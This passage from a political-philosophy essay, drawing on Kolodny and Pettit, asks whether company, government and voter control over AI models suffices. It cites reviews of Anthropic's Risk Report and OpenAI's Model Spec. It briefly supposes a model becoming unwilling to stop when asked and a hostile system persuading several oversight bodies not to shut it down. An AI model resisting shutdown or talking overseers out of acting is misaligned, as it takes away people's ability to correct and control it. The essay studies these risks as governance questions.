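Rules like these work mainly by shaping a model's character. A model trained to be willing to stop when asked is under control for as long as it stays willing. Pettit would want something that still worked if the model became unwilling. At present, that protection comes largely from the models' limited abilities. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims that differ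 from what people intend. The reviewers, who work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had only that report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

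A vast ability gap would remove the protection that METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) relied on most. The review agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research.

Better evidence about the models' character could make up for some of the lost protection, but it is hard to get. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. This kind of control limits how capable the next system becomes, and people can still exercise it because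 they don't have to outwit a system they haven't built yet.

### Whether a few companies' control is enough

If these rules worked perfectly, they would put models under the control of the companies that make them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes how OpenAI divides that control. OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Users have no vote on what the model must refuse. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) add in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that AI developers have had little independent guidance on writing such documents.

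This arrangement does not give people equal influence, since someone who drafts the Spec has far more say over the models than someone who uses them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that control of AI should not be concentrated in a few hands and that more people should help shape it. Letting people comment on a draft would be a step in that direction, but a company can ignore comments, and Kolodny asks for influence over what officials do. If a company controls its models and nobody controls the company, the public may be subordinate to its directors rather than to the models.

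Kolodny's defence of representative government suggests a way to fix this. As Wilson explains it, a citizen is not subordinate to officials if the people as a whole control them and she has as much influence as anyone else over what the people decide. Voters could control the government, the government could control the companies, and the companies could control their models. But the arrangement fails if any of these controls fails, for example if the government only receives safety reports from a company instead of controlling it.

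Control between elections is a further difficulty. Kolodny thinks voters can direct officials by electing candidates who run on clear platforms, and he does not require further popular control until the next election. Wilson wonders whether citizens would then be equals only on election day, much as Rousseau said the English were free only when they voted. That worry would be much greater with AI systems, which could transform an economy between elections. But Kolodny defends fairly independent judges and central bankers, so he need not object to a provider that ran the electricity supply without daily instructions. Voters would still need the power to change its mandate and enforce the change.

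Dividing control among several bodies would limit the harm any one of them could do. Suppose the provider stops only if at least three of five separate bodies vote to stop it, and each body has a 10% chance of voting wrongly, either to stop a harmless system or to leave a hostile one running. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is only about 0.9%. But the mistakes might not be independent, because a system that could talk one body out of acting might persuade the others with the same argument. The chance of failure could then be close to 10% again.
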